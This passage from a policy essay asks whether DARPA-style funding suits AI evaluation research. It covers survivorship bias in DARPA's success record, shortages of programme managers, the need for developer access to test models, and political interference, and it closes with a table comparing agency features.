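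The change could help evaluation research in particular, because a team that maintains testing software for five years needs engineers and steady management more than it needs a professor with three students, and it can struggle under rules written for universities.

HSARPA shows that the power to use other transactions achieves little on its own. NSF also needs staff who can write good milestones, recognise when a team has met them in name only, and stop funding work that is going badly. Its programme officers typically manage many more awards than a DARPA manager does, and NSF has little practice in ending weak projects. If NSF staffs X-Labs the way it staffs ordinary grants, the X-Labs awards may differ from those grants only in taking longer to negotiate.

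### The failures that lists of successes leave out

Arguments for copying DARPA usually begin with its successes. *An ARPA for Health Research*, by Sampat and Cook-Deegan, mentions the laser, the internet, robotics, autonomous vehicles, GPS and the platform for mRNA vaccines. It says only that DARPA contributed to these innovations, while less careful writers give DARPA all the credit.

The laser shows how much difference this makes. In 1959 the agency gave a company called TRG nearly $1m to build one, more than three times what it had asked for. Theodore Maiman built the first working laser the next year at a rival company, Hughes, which paid for the work itself. The agency supported early laser research, but in a study that traced the invention back to its funder, the TRG project would count as an ambitious failure.

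DARPA's failures seldom appear in such lists. From 1983 it spent about $1bn over a decade on Strategic Computing, from which it promised a self-driving military vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. The programme ended without producing the machine intelligence DARPA had wanted. Even this case is hard to judge, because a DARPA director later claimed that one piece of planning software, used to move American forces to the Gulf in 1990, had repaid decades of the agency's spending on AI.

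Counting only successes makes an old, large agency look better than a new, small one with the same skill. Suppose one programme in 50 produces a world-changing result. An agency that has run 500 programmes should have about ten such results, while one that has run 15, roughly ARIA's total so far, has a 74% chance of having none. This applies to criticism of the newer agencies as much as to praise of DARPA. Ten years without a world-changing result at ARIA would be weak evidence that the model had failed.

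The list of copies has the same bias because it leaves out agencies that never really started, such as ARPA-I, a transport version that Congress authorised in 2021 and then gave only a few million dollars. Six agencies are also far too few to separate the effects of budget, law, leadership and field. The best-supported features are those studied inside an agency, such as ARPA-E's selection of projects, and even that evidence is mostly correlational.

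### Does AI evaluation meet the conditions?

The record of the copies points to five conditions, and AI evaluation meets none of them completely.

AI evaluation research has some committed users. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test models and need better methods, and developers in Illinois will need auditors from 2028. But these users are much smaller than the Pentagon, and the developers may prefer an easy test. Users also may not adopt the methods they fund. Intelligence agencies paid for the forecasting tournament, which produced a better method, and then mostly carried on as before.

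DARPA's methods suit only part of AI evaluation and safety research. They depend on measurable goals, which exist for tools such as detectors and software proven correct, but not yet for research into why models deceive people.

The tightest constraint is probably the supply of managers. If each one directed $10m a year, it would take about 35 to direct the $351m that Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. They would need to understand current research, have no financial interest in a developer, and be willing to leave after four years. AI companies can pay such people far more. A funder could get by with fewer managers by assigning them only to programmes whose parts have to fit together and using ordinary grants for the rest.

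AI evaluators usually need a developer's permission to test anything beyond its public product. Most agencies modelled on DARPA never faced this problem. ARPA-E, for example, does not need an oil company's permission to test a battery. Giving programme managers more discretion does not solve it. DARPA may have more leverage than most funders because AI companies want defence contracts, and AI Forge will show whether that leverage gets researchers anything better than cloud access.

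Protection from political control is weakest in the United States. The government has removed the head of ARPA-H and cancelled NSF grants on a large scale. In 2025 it dropped "safety" from the name of its AI institute, now CAISI, and refocused the institute on national security and competitiveness. British law protects ARIA better. Private foundations avoid political control, but they have to satisfy a few donors.

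| Feature | Where tried | Result | Condition it needs | Does AI evaluation meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes designed by fixed-term experts | IARPA, ARPA-E, ARPA-H, ARIA | Works as a way of running an agency; no proof that it chooses better problems | Available managers | Barely, because developers compete for the same people |
| Discretion to overrule reviewers | ARPA-E | Low-scoring projects did not do clearly worse | Managers with expertise and no conflict of interest | Partly, because the field is small and closely connected |
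| Stopping or changing projects | IARPA, ARPA-E, SPRIND, ARIA | Worked well in IARPA's forecasting tournament; effect unclear elsewhere | A measurable goal | Yes for many tools, no for open questions |
| Independent testing | IARPA | Exposed failures that the teams' own tests missed | Access to models | Yes for public models, otherwise only if developers agree |
| A user close to the agency | HSARPA, IARPA | Pulled HSARPA towards short-term work; made limited use of IARPA's forecasting methods | A user committed to acting on results, without control of the research budget | Partly, through government institutes and coming audit laws |
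| A separate budget and leadership | ARPA-E, ARPA-H, ARIA; missing at HSARPA | ARPA-E survived attempts to close it, while HSARPA lost most of its work | Protection from political control | Fairly well in Britain, poorly in the United States |
| Other transactions | HSARPA, ARPA-E, ARPA-H, NSF's X-Labs | Did not save HSARPA; no results yet from X-Labs | Staff who can negotiate and enforce milestones | Partly, because few people know both the research and the contracts |
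| Challenges revisited every six months | AI Forge | No results yet | Users and researchers who keep taking part | Probably, while interest in AI stays high |
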